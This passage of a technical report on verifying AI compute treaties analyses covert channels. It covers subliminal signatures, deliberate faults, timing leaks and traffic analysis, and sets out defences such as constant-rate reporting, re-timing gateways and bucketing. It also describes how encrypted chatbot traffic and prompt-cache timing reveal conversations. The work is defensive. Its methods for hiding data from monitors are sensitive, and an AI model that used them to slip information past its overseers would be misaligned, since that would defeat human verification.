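x = ω^r mod p

and solves for y in

m = u·x + r·y mod (p − 1)

The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can check it by testing whether ω^m equals k^x · x^y, mod p. A malicious device uses a secret message in place of r. The signature is still valid, and a receiver who knows u can extract the secret:

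r = (m − u·x) / y mod (p − 1)

In a small example, p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 7, which makes k = 17. To sign the verdict "pass", coded as 10, and hide the number 13, the device calculates x = 21 and y = 3. Both sides of the public check come to 9, so the prover accepts the signature. The verifier puts u, x, y and the verdict into the last formula and gets 13. Real signatures use far larger numbers, and Simmons wrote in 1998 that the most popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

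This method requires the verifier to know the device's signing key, which is possible if the verifier installed the key and kept a copy. If the device generates its key after both parties have sealed the device, the verifier needs a slower method. The firmware can keep drawing new random numbers until certain bits of the signature match the next bits of the secret. Hiding ten bits takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and each additional bit doubles the work. At ten bits per signature, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 verdicts.

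A device can also leak its signing key without hiding a message. The equation for y has two secrets, u and r, so anyone who can predict r can normally calculate u. A verifier might therefore sabotage the random number generator and leave the signing software untouched. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a related secret number and used it to predict future output from a short sample. The study of such backdoors is called kleptography. If a backdoor is well designed, the generator's output passes statistical tests, and someone who finds the backdoor still cannot use it without the designer's secret.

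### How much can one fault carry?

The prover can fix the format, timing and signature of a verdict in advance, but it can't make a device work. Cankaya's figure of one bit per deliberate fault goes back to Yen and Joye's *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (2000), which describes an attack on security devices such as smart cards. The attacker briefly disturbs the device during a calculation and observes only whether the answer is still correct. If the disturbed step matters only when a certain bit of the key is 1, a correct answer shows that the bit is 0. Checking results before releasing them does not help, because the attacker notices when an answer is withheld.

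Each attempt in that attack reveals at most one bit, because the attacker chooses the moment and the device can only succeed or fail. A malicious device that chooses which of its many verdicts to spoil can send more than one bit with a single fault. For example, the firmware could send the 13 bits 1011001110101 (5,749 in binary) by letting 5,749 verdicts through and spoiling the next one. The verifier would recover all 13 bits by counting the verdicts before the gap.

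If a device spoils k of n verdicts, the number of possible patterns is "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k items from n. The faults can therefore carry

log2 (n choose k) bits

| Verdicts | 1 fault | 10 faults | 26 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 (one a day for a year) | 8.5 bits | 63 bits | 132 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 111 bits | 257 bits |
| 7.3 million (20,000 chips, one a day each for a year) | 22.8 bits | 206 bits | 504 bits |

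A device can leak an entire 256-bit key through 26 faults among 10,000 verdicts, although the one-bit rule would predict a leak of only 26 bits. That failure rate, 0.26%, might not seem unusual. If malicious firmware in 20,000 chips could coordinate, 13 faults among them in a year would be enough. A device can leak more per fault if it can fail in different ways that the verifier can tell apart. With three kinds of fault, ten faults among 10,000 verdicts can carry 127 bits instead of 111.

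Genuine faults make the message harder to read, but they are not a reliable defence. If 1% of verdicts failed at random, genuine faults would be ten times as common as the ten deliberate ones. With a good error-correcting code, the deliberate faults could still carry up to about 66 bits.

### Setting a fault budget

The parties should therefore set their fault budget (the limit on faults they will tolerate) in bits and account for how many verdicts the device sends. A maximum failure rate is not enough, because the total leak grows with the number of verdicts. If the permitted rate were one fault per 1,000 verdicts, a device could send a 256-bit key in about 23,000 verdicts without exceeding it.

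To protect keys, the parties can combine the fault budget with regular key replacement. Eleven faults among 10,000 verdicts can leak about 121 bits, which leaves about 135 bits of a 256-bit key unknown. A twelfth fault would leave only about 125, so if the treaty requires at least 128 bits to remain unknown, the parties would have to replace the key after the eleventh. The new key must not pass through the suspect device, or the firmware could start leaking that key too. No practical fault budget can hide a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a large training run is under way, because one fault at a prearranged time is enough to reveal it.

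Three computers in the auditing environment must agree before anything leaves it. If the verifier's computer keeps disagreeing while the other two match, the prover has good reason to suspect it. If all three were equally unreliable, the chance that the verifier's computer would cause ten faults in a row would be about 1 in 59,000. The budget should therefore count faults separately for each computer.

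The parties could also require a device to repeat a failed calculation before the verifier sees any sign of a problem. Most brief glitches would disappear on the second attempt, so the permitted number of faults could be much lower. A malicious device would have to fail repeatedly on the same input, and the prover could then remove the device and examine it. The repeated calculation must finish before the verdict is due, or the delay would reveal the fault.

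### Copying, recomputing and re-timing

The best-developed defence against the other hiding places is part of the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026. This gateway for a data centre's traffic contains a hash processor that the verifier trusts and the prover does not. The hashes leave through a chain of simple optical parts and equipment that belongs to the prover:

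1. A splitter copies the hash processor's output to the prover, who recomputes the hashes and compares them.
2. A re-timing device, which the prover controls, receives the hashes and sends them on at moments that don't depend on when they arrived. It converts the light to an electrical signal and back, so messages hidden in the colour or brightness of the original light do not survive.
3. A second splitter, placed after the re-timing device, gives the verifier's equipment a copy. If the prover has changed or dropped a hash, the verifier's equipment can detect it.

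Both sides have to trust the splitters, though neither has to trust the other's processors. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. Cankaya expects inspectors to be able to check splitters under a microscope, and suggests making them easy to swap so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

The prover should also hold each hash in the re-timing device until its own calculation matches. If it lets the originals through and only checks copies, the verifier's device could send a 256-bit key in place of a 256-bit hash. The prover would detect this immediately, but the key would already have leaked. The risk of being caught probably deters routine spying, but may not if one key would unlock something very valuable. If the prover holds the hash, the attempted theft becomes a missing message, which counts towards the fault budget.

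Aarne and Petrie describe a similar comparison inside the chip's enclosure. Two rival blocs would each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the two processors' outputs differed. A malicious processor could then not send an altered message, but it could still control when the device shuts down.

Even a correct hash can reveal something if it covers very little data. Cankaya and colleagues consider a language model that sends its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use the results to identify each token sent. A chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin could try 5.2 × 10^20 combinations in a month, enough to identify any sequence of about four tokens, or about seven if the verifier tries only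 the 1,000 most likely continuations at each step. Putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over 100 network frames (the units in which the traffic travels) would prevent this.

### Values that the prover cannot recompute

The prover can check a hash by recomputing it, because the prover has the same data and only one answer is right. The same method works for a pass or fail verdict under a fixed rule, but not for random numbers or for signatures made with a key that the prover must never have. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades. *A Progress Report on Subliminal-Free Channels* (Burmester, Desmedt and colleagues, 1996) describes early efforts to design communication with no room for hidden messages.

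One solution is for both parties to generate the random numbers together. Each party's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, which commits the device to that choice. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number.

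Cankaya and colleagues use this method for the technical fields of network messages. In ordinary internet traffic, a computer picks a port number for each connection, typically from about 28,000 possibilities, and can hide almost 15 bits in the choice. The gateway replaces the port number with a jointly generated one and translates the replies back. Fixed values would also stop the leak, but in some fields, predictable values would let outsiders hijack connections. The devices generate the numbers in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order, so the method doesn't delay the traffic.

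A variation works for signatures similar to Elgamal's. The device picks r and sends the prover x = ω^r. The prover replies with a random number a, and the device has to sign with r + a. The prover can confirm this without learning r by checking that the signature contains x · ω^a. The device could still refuse to sign until the result happened to encode the bits it was hiding, but hiding ten bits this way would take about 1,000 refusals, all visible to the prover.

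Another option is a signature scheme with only one valid signature for each message. RSA with fixed padding has this property if the key is properly formed. A valid signature then shows the prover that the device could not have produced a different valid one for the same message. Some schemes, such as the widely used Ed25519, calculate r from the key and the message by a fixed formula. That protects against bad random numbers but not against malicious firmware, because the prover can't tell whether the device followed the formula. Single-signature schemes may be hard to keep in a long treaty, since ML-DSA, an American standard designed to resist quantum computers, allows many valid signatures for the same message.

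A device that generates its own key can also choose a public key that contains a hidden message. Joint random numbers can prevent this too. The risk arises only when the device makes a new key, which is a reason to restrict when it can make one.

A cryptographic reverse firewall removes hidden messages without the device's cooperation. It is called "reverse" because it protects the owner from harmful traffic going out rather than coming in. With some signature schemes, anyone can turn a valid signature into a different, random-looking one that is also valid for the same message. The prover can put a machine on the outgoing line that does this to the signature on every verdict. The verifier can still check the new signature, but anything the device hid in the old one is gone. The machine does not need the signing key, so a dishonest prover cannot use it to forge a verdict, but could use it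 to block one. Most standard signature schemes do not allow this kind of change, so the parties would have to choose one that does.

### Estimates for a dishonest prover

Cankaya and colleagues also estimate how much information could secretly get through the gateway, but they consider the opposite threat, in which a prover has done forbidden work in a monitored data centre and wants to smuggle out the results in its ordinary traffic. Their estimates do not cover how much a verdict could leak to the verifier.

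| Hiding place | Estimated leak | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window | Send a fixed number of packets per connection |
| The point at which a response breaks off | About 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day | Look for suspicious failure rates or add false failures |
| Choice of words in a model's answers | About 0.1 bits per token, or 40 million bits a second | Make the model's calculations exactly repeatable |

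The first estimate assumes a link that carries 100 gigabits a second in packets of 200 bytes. Up to 625,000 packets fit into a 10-millisecond window, so a prover that could choose how many to send could encode about 19 bits per window (log2 of 625,000), or about 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more, so Cankaya and colleagues would have the gateway put them in a fixed order. Verdicts also need a fixed order if several leave together.

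The second estimate assumes responses of up to 8,000 tokens. A prover can break off a response after any token and blame the hardware, so each false failure can carry log2(8,000), or about 13, bits. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. This estimate counts the choice of where to break off, which the one-bit rule in Cankaya's own draft leaves out. But the 13 bits do not apply to a short verdict, which has far fewer places to break off.

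The last row shows by far the largest leak. It assumes that the whole cluster is answering users and that the prover controls every answer. A one-terabyte model could then leave the data centre in under three days.

Cankaya and colleagues published the design of the Secure Gateway Device before anyone had validated it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at that speed, although those systems assume that one party can trust the device. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

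Cankaya's working draft, which is newer than the paper, still calls for engineering tests and attempts to break the design. According to the draft, nobody has yet built this kind of traffic filter into the circuits of a configurable chip, which would be harder to sabotage than the programmable switch used so far. The draft also doesn't settle how processors that distrust each other could safely raise an alarm when they disagree.

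## Do fixed schedules, padding and batching stop the leakage?

A re-timing device can hide when a verdict became ready only if the time it sends the verdict doesn't depend on the work behind it. The strictest method is constant-rate reporting, which sends one fixed-length message every period, whether or not the chips did any work. Defences with less overhead add random delays, release results in batches or round durations up to a few allowed values. The evidence on all these methods comes from theory, tests on ordinary software and experiments with encrypted chatbot traffic.

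### A constant-rate reporter

A constant-rate reporter goes through the same steps in every period:

1. At a fixed cut-off time, the guarantee processor closes its log. Anything the chips do afterwards counts towards the next period.
2. The processor runs the check, signs the verdict and adds filler until the message has its fixed length. These steps can take a varying amount of time.
3. The processor puts the finished message in a small memory before a fixed deadline.
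4. At the release time, a separate clock makes the transmitter send the contents of that memory. The checking software cannot trigger, delay or cancel the transmission.

If each period has length P and the schedule starts at t₀, message number n leaves at

t(n) = t₀ + n × P + J(n)

where J(n) is the small random error of the clock and the network. The timing then carries 0 bits about the workload, provided that four conditions hold:

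- The parties choose P and t₀ in advance, and nobody changes them when the workload changes.
- Every check finishes before the deadline, whatever the chips were doing.
- The error J(n) does not depend on the workload. Quartz clocks speed up or slow down slightly as their temperature changes. If a busy server warmed its clock enough to shift it by one part in a million, the clock would drift by 86 milliseconds a day. The release clock therefore belongs outside the server, and a time signal from elsewhere should correct it.
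- Every message has the same length and the same number of network packets, whether it contains a pass or a fail and whether or not the chips worked.

Ordinary traffic padding fills idle periods with dummy messages that the recipient recognises and discards. This hides the gaps from an eavesdropper, but in a treaty the recipient is the one trying to learn something, so the reports sent in idle periods have to be genuine verdicts. "No violation in this period" can be true of both idle and busy days, so the device can send it on either. This hides which days were idle as long as no other field shows whether there was any work.

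Engineers who test a reporter have to examine timing and content together. *Quantifying Timing Leaks and Cost Optimisation* (Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky, 2008) compares two systems that each take one time step in half of all runs and two in the other half, and that each produce two possible results equally often. Testing only the timing or only the results cannot distinguish the systems. In the first system, the time and the result are unrelated, but in the second, one result always takes two steps and the other always takes one. If the second system sent encrypted verdicts, an eavesdropper could learn every verdict from its timing without decrypting it.

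### Late and missing messages

If a check misses its deadline, the device has nothing to send, and the verifier learns that the check was unusually slow. Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, analyse this problem for a cloud system that releases a program's output only at fixed intervals. An outside observer learns only whether the output was ready, which is at most one bit per interval. A program that always finishes in time leaks nothing through its timing, while one that misses half its deadlines could leak that full bit per interval. A program with several output lines can leak more than one bit per interval unless all the lines share a schedule, so a site with several reporters should run them from one clock.

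An overrun, like a deliberate fault, can leak information through its position in a series of messages. Braun and colleagues put the limit at log2(N) bits per overrun for N messages, but add that even one bit can be too much. If only one secret makes the check miss its deadline, the first overrun identifies that secret.

Braun and colleagues made overruns rare by timing their code on a heavily loaded machine and setting the limit so that at most one measured run in 100,000 exceeded it. They needed a tight limit because users were waiting for the answer, but a treaty device can allow far more time than any check needs. If a check still overruns, the device should not hide this by repeating the previous verdict, because that would certify a period that nobody had checked.

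Outages break the schedule in the same way, although a battery can keep the reporter running through a short power cut. If a message is lost, requesting another copy would give one more chance to test whether the device is on. The parties can avoid such requests by making each verdict also cover earlier periods, so the next scheduled message replaces the lost one.

### Random delay

A random delay is easy to add, but it is a poor bargain. Take the earlier example of a guarantee processor that hashes a model's weights at 10 gigabytes a second. Its replies take between 1.2 and 200.2 seconds for models of 10 to 2,000 gigabytes. Suppose the device now adds a random delay of up to ten minutes, with every length equally likely. If A is the range of the original durations and D is the longest delay, the observed times fall within a range of A + D. One reply can therefore leak at most

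log2(1 + A/D) = log2(1 + 199/600) ≈ 0.41 bits

The protection weakens with repetition. An observer can keep only the fastest reply, since the shortest of n such delays averages D/(n + 1). After a year of daily replies, that average is 1.6 seconds, which is short enough to estimate the size of an unchanged model to within roughly 16 gigabytes. Averaging all the replies would leave a typical error of about 9 seconds, so using the fastest reply is the better attack here.

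The random delay averages 300 seconds. Making every reply as slow as the slowest one would add less delay and hide the size completely. Wu and Ford note that early proposals to add random noise had no formal limit on leakage. The device must also draw its random delay in constant time, or an observer could estimate the delay and subtract it, as Jin and colleagues did with the noise in privacy software.

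### Batching

The effect of batching depends on what triggers the release. If a device sends job verdicts in batches of 100, the time between batches shows how long the chips took to finish 100 jobs. If it sends whatever it has every Sunday at midnight, the timing reveals nothing, but the number of verdicts shows how many jobs finished that week. A batch of 0 to 100 verdicts leaks up to 6.7 bits through its size, in addition to one bit for each verdict.

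The device could pad every batch to 100 entries, but the verifier reads the entries and would recognise the empty ones. Merging the batch into a single verdict is safer, because that verdict leaks no more than any other pass or fail. If the parties need separate verdicts, they should give each chip group a permanent place in the batch, so that the number and order of entries never vary.

### Bucketing

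Bucketing rounds each duration up to one of a few allowed values. With k values, each answer's timing leaks at most log2(k) bits. For example, the hashing device could reply after 30 seconds for models of up to 298 gigabytes and after 210 seconds for larger ones. The verifier would then learn only whether the model is larger than 298 gigabytes. The table compares the defences for a 70-gigabyte model that stays the same all year.

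| Defence | Average wait for a reply | Leak from one reply | Leak from a year of daily replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 seconds | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| Random delay of up to ten minutes | 307 seconds | At most 0.4 bits | About 5.5 bits |
| Two buckets | 30 seconds | At most 1 bit | At most 1 bit |
| Every reply after 210 seconds | 210 seconds | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Two buckets limit the leak to one bit for the whole year only if the verifier cannot influence the check. Suppose the verifier can choose how many times the device reads through the weights. Four passes over a 70-gigabyte model take 28.2 seconds and fall in the faster bucket, while five take 35.2 seconds and fall in the slower one. From these two replies, the verifier can work out that the model is between 60 and 75 gigabytes.

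Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* that this weakness can be as bad as the one-bit-per-answer limit allows. In their counterexample, the attacker names a position in the secret, and the program runs for a short time if that bit is 0 and a long time if it is 1. With two buckets, the attacker can read an n-bit secret in n queries. They also prove that bucketing is safe if the running time doesn't depend on anything the attacker chooses, though it may depend on the secret, and the program's ordinary answers are secure by themselves. The guarantee weakens as the number of buckets grows. In a treaty, the parties could meet the condition on running time by fixing every question and sample size in advance.

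The signing step can come close to this condition through blinding, which mixes each calculation with fresh random numbers. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) prove that blinding and bucketing together keep public-key encryption secure against timing attacks. They assume the encryption is semantically secure, meaning that nobody can practically learn anything about a message from its encrypted form.

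A counting argument shows why the combination is so effective. With blinding, the running times behave like independent random draws, so their order carries no information about the key. Only the number of replies in each bucket matters. With k buckets and n replies, the total leak is at most

(k − 1) × log2(n + 1) bits

With two buckets, ten years of daily signatures could therefore leak at most 11.8 bits of a 256-bit key, compared with 3,650 bits under the general limit of one bit per answer.

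### Predictive mitigation

Predictive mitigation sets a schedule from public information and slows it whenever a prediction fails. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that sits between a system and its observers and delays the system's outputs to limit how much information their timing reveals. Designers can make the limit as low as they like if they accept slower service.

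In a common version, the interval between outputs doubles after each failure. A device that reports daily switches to every two days after its first miss, every four days after its second, and so on, so it can miss at most 11 reports in ten years. Each miss can fall on any of about 3,650 days and so reveals at most 11.8 bits, for a total of about 130 bits. A daily schedule that stayed the same after every miss could leak up to 3,650 bits.

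But after 11 misses, the verifier would wait more than five years for the next report. Wu and Ford criticise predictive mitigation because its delays can grow without limit. Under a treaty, a dishonest prover could also miss reports deliberately to make inspections less frequent. The parties could instead allow three doublings, which would slow reports to one every eight days, and investigate any further miss. The timing of three misses in ten years reveals at most 33 bits.

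### A comparison on one small program

*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) compared predictive mitigation and bucketing on a short program whose secret is a 10-bit number from 1 to 1,023. The program's running time depends on the number of ones in the secret's binary form multiplied by the number of ones in a public input. Without a defence, the timing sorts the secrets into ten classes, one for each possible number of ones, and leaks an average of 2.7 bits.

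Predictive mitigation with doubling reduced the ten classes to four and the average leak to 1 bit, but increased the running time by 39.9%. Bucketing with two allowed times left two classes for an observer who did not know the public inputs, but seven for an observer who did. The leak to the second observer was 2.4 bits, almost as much as with no defence. The running time moves from the faster bucket to the slower one at different public inputs for different secrets, so an observer who knows the inputs can learn about the secret from where the change happens.

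Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues designed their own method to defend against observers who know the inputs. It treats each secret's running time across all public inputs as a curve and merges whole curves. Secrets with up to six ones then always take as long as those with six, and all the others take as long as those with ten. This left two classes of secrets and added 43.1% to the running time. That is only a little more than predictive mitigation added, and the method hid considerably more.

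### How padding itself can leak

A carelessly written padding loop can reveal part of the duration it is meant to hide. The loop reads the clock repeatedly and stops once the target time has passed. Suppose the target is 10,000 clock cycles and each turn of the loop takes 50. If the calculation finishes after 7,012 cycles, the loop reads the clock at 7,062, 7,112 and so on, and stops at 10,012. If the calculation finishes after 7,030 cycles, the loop stops at 10,030. The padded time has the same remainder as the original duration when divided by 50, which can reveal up to 5.6 bits.

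Braun and colleagues describe this flaw and fix it by adding several short random waits before the loop starts. The waits make every remainder almost equally likely, so the stopping time no longer depends on the calculation. The device must draw unpredictable random numbers before the calculation begins, so that drawing them does not count towards the duration. A verifier abroad could hardly measure a difference of 50 cycles, about 17 billionths of a second on a 3-gigahertz processor, but the prover might use such differences to steal the signing key.

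To save time, many chatbot services reuse work from earlier prompts that began with the same words. If an attacker sends a prompt that begins the same way as someone else's, the reply starts sooner, so the attacker can reconstruct the other prompt by guessing it piece by piece. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays the fast replies to make them look slow, and identifies several ways this can go wrong.

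Holding back only the first token reveals the delay, because the model keeps generating tokens in the meantime and they then come out in a burst. Mirage instead delays every token by the same amount. A compliance report that spans several network packets likewise needs a fixed gap between packets.

The order of replies can also leak information. If an attacker sends several guesses at once, some servers process the closest match first, so the correct guess comes back first. Mirage holds these replies as a group and releases them in random order. For verdicts, a fixed order is better, because a malicious device could hide a message in an order that is supposed to be random.

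The target time also matters. Yan and Zhang found that lower-overhead schemes, which tried to imitate the natural spread of slow replies, left detectable differences among the slowest ones. They therefore pad to a time by which about 97% of genuinely slow replies would have arrived. In tests on 500 samples and three models, this reduced the attacks' success rate to nearly that of random guessing.

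Mirage also raises and lowers its target with the server's load, because a fixed target would be too short at busy times. This is harmless when the secret is another customer's prompt. But under a treaty, the load itself may be secret, and a target that changed with the load would reveal it. The chip reporter therefore needs a fixed deadline long enough for the busiest day.

### Padding and batching in encrypted chatbot traffic

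Traffic analysis means trying to learn what encrypted messages are about from their size, direction and timing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how well it works on language models with no special defence. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt, out of six categories, with 76.7% accuracy, against about 17% for guessing. When several AI agents worked on a shared task, it identified the kind of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7% accuracy. In all these tests the observer already had labelled examples of every possibility, which is easier than recognising something new.

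Padding and batching only modestly weakened such attacks in *Whisper Leak*, an experiment by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). They trained classifiers to recognise whether an encrypted conversation was about the legality of money laundering. The table shows classifier scores with and without each defence. The score combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic with the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100% and a random one about 50%.

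| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of random length in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

All three results are for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to defend. For most of the other models they tested, batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk. They thought random filler probably reduced the risk enough that it no longer mattered in practice, but warned that better attacks could change this.

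*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to reconstruct whole conversations from traffic that services had partly protected, and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each one. It also simulated extra protection by inserting copies of real packets at random positions. Adding up to 20% more packets lowered the accuracy of topic recognition by only about 2% on average. With one copy added for every real packet, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%, depending on the service and the subject.

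These defences hide some details of a conversation's traffic but still reveal general features, such as when it starts and how long it lasts. A stream of fixed-length verdicts has much less of this structure, even without the defences. In the tests by McDonald and Bar Or, one type of classifier had an average score of 97.1% when it used only packet sizes and 71.8% when it used only timing. Fixing the message length removes the information in packet sizes, which was the more revealing, and a fixed schedule removes the information in timing.

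### Why constant-rate traffic is cheap for verdicts

McDonald and Bar Or write that padding packets to a uniform size and sending them at a fixed rate gives strong protection but significantly increases bandwidth use and delay. They prefer dummy packets because users can still see each word as soon as the model produces it.

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in website fingerprinting, where an observer identifies the site someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. BuFLO, a defence from 2012, sends packets of equal size at equal intervals for at least a set time. If a page takes longer than that to load, the stream continues until the page has finished loading, so an observer can still learn something about the page from the stream's length. A longer minimum time would hide more pages but waste more traffic on the small ones.

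The internet standard RFC 9347, published in 2023, can avoid this leak on a permanent encrypted link between two networks. The sender splits or combines the real data to fit packets of equal size, fills any remaining space with padding, and transmits the packets at a constant rate. An observer sees the same stream whether the link is busy or idle. The standard also has a mode that sends packets more slowly when the network is congested, which saves capacity but makes the timing depend on conditions along the route.

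Constant-rate traffic takes far more bandwidth than web browsing needs, because people browse in short bursts and do not want to wait. A 3-megabyte page that has to arrive within a second needs 24 megabits a second. A connection that ran at this rate all day would carry 259 gigabytes, while someone who opened 100 such pages would need only 0.3 gigabytes, so more than 99.8% of the traffic would be padding.

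Everyone knows in advance how many verdicts there will be and how long each one is, so the peak rate equals the average rate and hardly any capacity is wasted. A 4-kilobyte message every day adds up to 1.5 megabytes a year. Even if 20,000 chips each sent one every minute, they would use about 11 megabits a second, or roughly 0.01% of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link. The main drawback is that the verifier learns of a violation later.

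### A daily report for 20,000 chips

The following hypothetical design applies constant-rate reporting to the site with 20,000 accelerators. One reporter collects the chips' results and sends a single verdict for the whole site.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Period | One message a day, at 12:00:00 |
| Cut-off | Records up to 11:00 |
| Deadline | The signed message is ready by 11:55 |
| Question | Has all monitored work since 1 January followed the rules? |
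| Size | 4,096 bytes, in three packets with fixed gaps |
| Idle day | The same message as on any other day |
| Late check or outage | No message |
| Lost message | No second copy, because the next verdict covers the same days |

The deadline leaves 55 minutes for the check. Hashing the largest permitted model (2,000 gigabytes) takes 200 seconds, and the servers can work in parallel, so a server could repeat a failed calculation several times without delaying the report. The message has room for a 3,309-byte ML-DSA signature, the verdict, the rule version and proof that the report is new. The reporter and its clock have their own battery and are outside the server hall.

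The question covers the whole year so far, which limits the leak in two ways. A lost message does no lasting harm to the verifier, and the verdict can change only once, from pass to fail. If no messages are missing, a year of reports can carry at most 8.5 bits, the same limit as for questions that stop at the first fail.

Missing messages can leak additional information. If the parties allow up to three silent days a year and investigate a fourth, the silent days can form about 8.1 million patterns, enough to convey 23 bits. The table compares the complete design with looser arrangements.

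| Arrangement | Most that a year of reports can leak |
|---|---|
| One verdict a day, released at any second | 6,350 bits |
| One verdict a day at noon, or silence | 579 bits |
| Yearly question at noon, with up to three silent days | 31.5 bits |
| Yearly question at noon, with no silent days | 8.5 bits |

For an honest prover, the actual leak should be much smaller than 31.5 bits, because expected passes and random faults in the reporter reveal nothing about the chips' work. A silent day matters only if the prover wants to hide its cause, such as a power failure at noon that outlasts the battery.

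The prover can reduce this remaining leak with a second reporter on a separate power supply. Both would receive the same results, and a simple switch would send the second one's message if the first had none ready at 11:55. If each reporter failed independently on one day in 100, both would fail on the same day about once in 27 years (one day in 10,000). However, the two reporters' messages must look the same to the verifier, or it could tell when the first reporter had failed. Each reporter therefore needs its own signing key in an anonymous group, or the prover's gateway must replace the signature with one that does not identify the device.

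## What does the verifier give up when reports are delayed, fixed or combined?

A fixed daily verdict for a whole site protects the prover but weakens verification. A violation can continue until the next report is due. A prover who knows when a check will happen can prepare for it, and a fail verdict for the whole site does not identify the chip at fault. Harack and colleagues call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

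### A ten-day violation

Suppose a site with 20,000 accelerators breaks a rule for ten days. The hardware monitors the chips continuously, and each report covers everything since the last one. The delay is longest if the prover starts breaking the rule just after a cut-off.

| Reports | Average delay, if the violation starts at random | Longest delay | Forbidden work already done after the longest delay |
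|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12 hours | 1 day | 10% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 70% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 100% |

With monthly reports, the violation may have been over for 20 days before the verifier hears of it.

The acceptable delay depends on how quickly a violation becomes dangerous. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency decides how often to inspect based on a target detection time for each kind of material.

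A chip treaty could set how often a site must report based on how long the site would take to exceed the computation cap. A site with 20,000 accelerators takes 116 days to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and a month's delay in reporting would let it overshoot by 26%. A site with 200,000 accelerators would reach the cap in under 12 days and could overshoot by 260% in a month, so larger sites need to report more often.

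### Checks that the prover can see coming

Some checks only take a snapshot, for example by hashing the software in memory. If the snapshot always happens at noon, the prover can load approved software at 11:55 and return to forbidden work at 12:05.

*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a device that regularly measures its own memory and stores the results until a verifier collects them. A violation that begins and ends between two measurements goes unnoticed, and the verifier learns of any other violation only at the next collection. A treaty device could therefore measure its memory often but report rarely. On the paper's test board, measuring 10 megabytes took 286 milliseconds, while handing over stored results took 0.015 milliseconds.

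Carpent and colleagues suggest that the device use its secret key to compute irregular measurement times, to catch malicious software that hides between measurements. A treaty device would have to hide these times from the prover. If a forbidden job ran for two hours a day, one random snapshot a day would have a 1 in 12 chance of catching it, and 30 daily snapshots would have a 93% chance of catching it at least once. The device could still report all 30 results together on a fixed date.

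Random snapshots also leave gaps, as *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out, and measuring often enough to catch every brief violation is impractical. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".) FlexHEG's running counters and the network taps avoid these gaps because they record continuously.

### Committing now and auditing later

Once the prover has committed to its records with a hash, the verifier can wait months before checking any of them. Observation is immediate, but disclosure can happen later.

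In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten apply this idea to North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea fears that an attacker could use the list to choose targets. The escrow divides the map into 151,200 points and creates an entry for each, whether or not there is a site. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this for 18 levels until one hash is left. North Korea would hand over only that top hash. To disclose a site later, it would reveal the site's entry and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the top one, without revealing anything about other places.

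A site with 20,000 chips could do the same with its 480,000 hourly records a day, including those for idle hours, and send one 32-byte hash at a fixed time. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each periodic commitment also cover the previous one, which would stop the prover from quietly replacing an earlier day's records. They also include a nonce from the other party in each entry to prove that the commitment is fresh.

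The records have to come from taps or guarantee processors that the prover cannot deceive, because a hash does not make a record true. A hash also does not stop a violation, so if the audit takes place three months later, the prover may already have finished training a forbidden model.

### How many records to check

The verifier does not need to audit everything. If a fraction p of all records violates the rule and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

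1 − (1 − p)^n

because each check misses with probability 1 − p. For example, 3,000 checks detect a violation rate of 0.1% with about 95% probability. As Cankaya and colleagues point out, the result does not depend on the total amount of data, so it is the same for a million records or a trillion.

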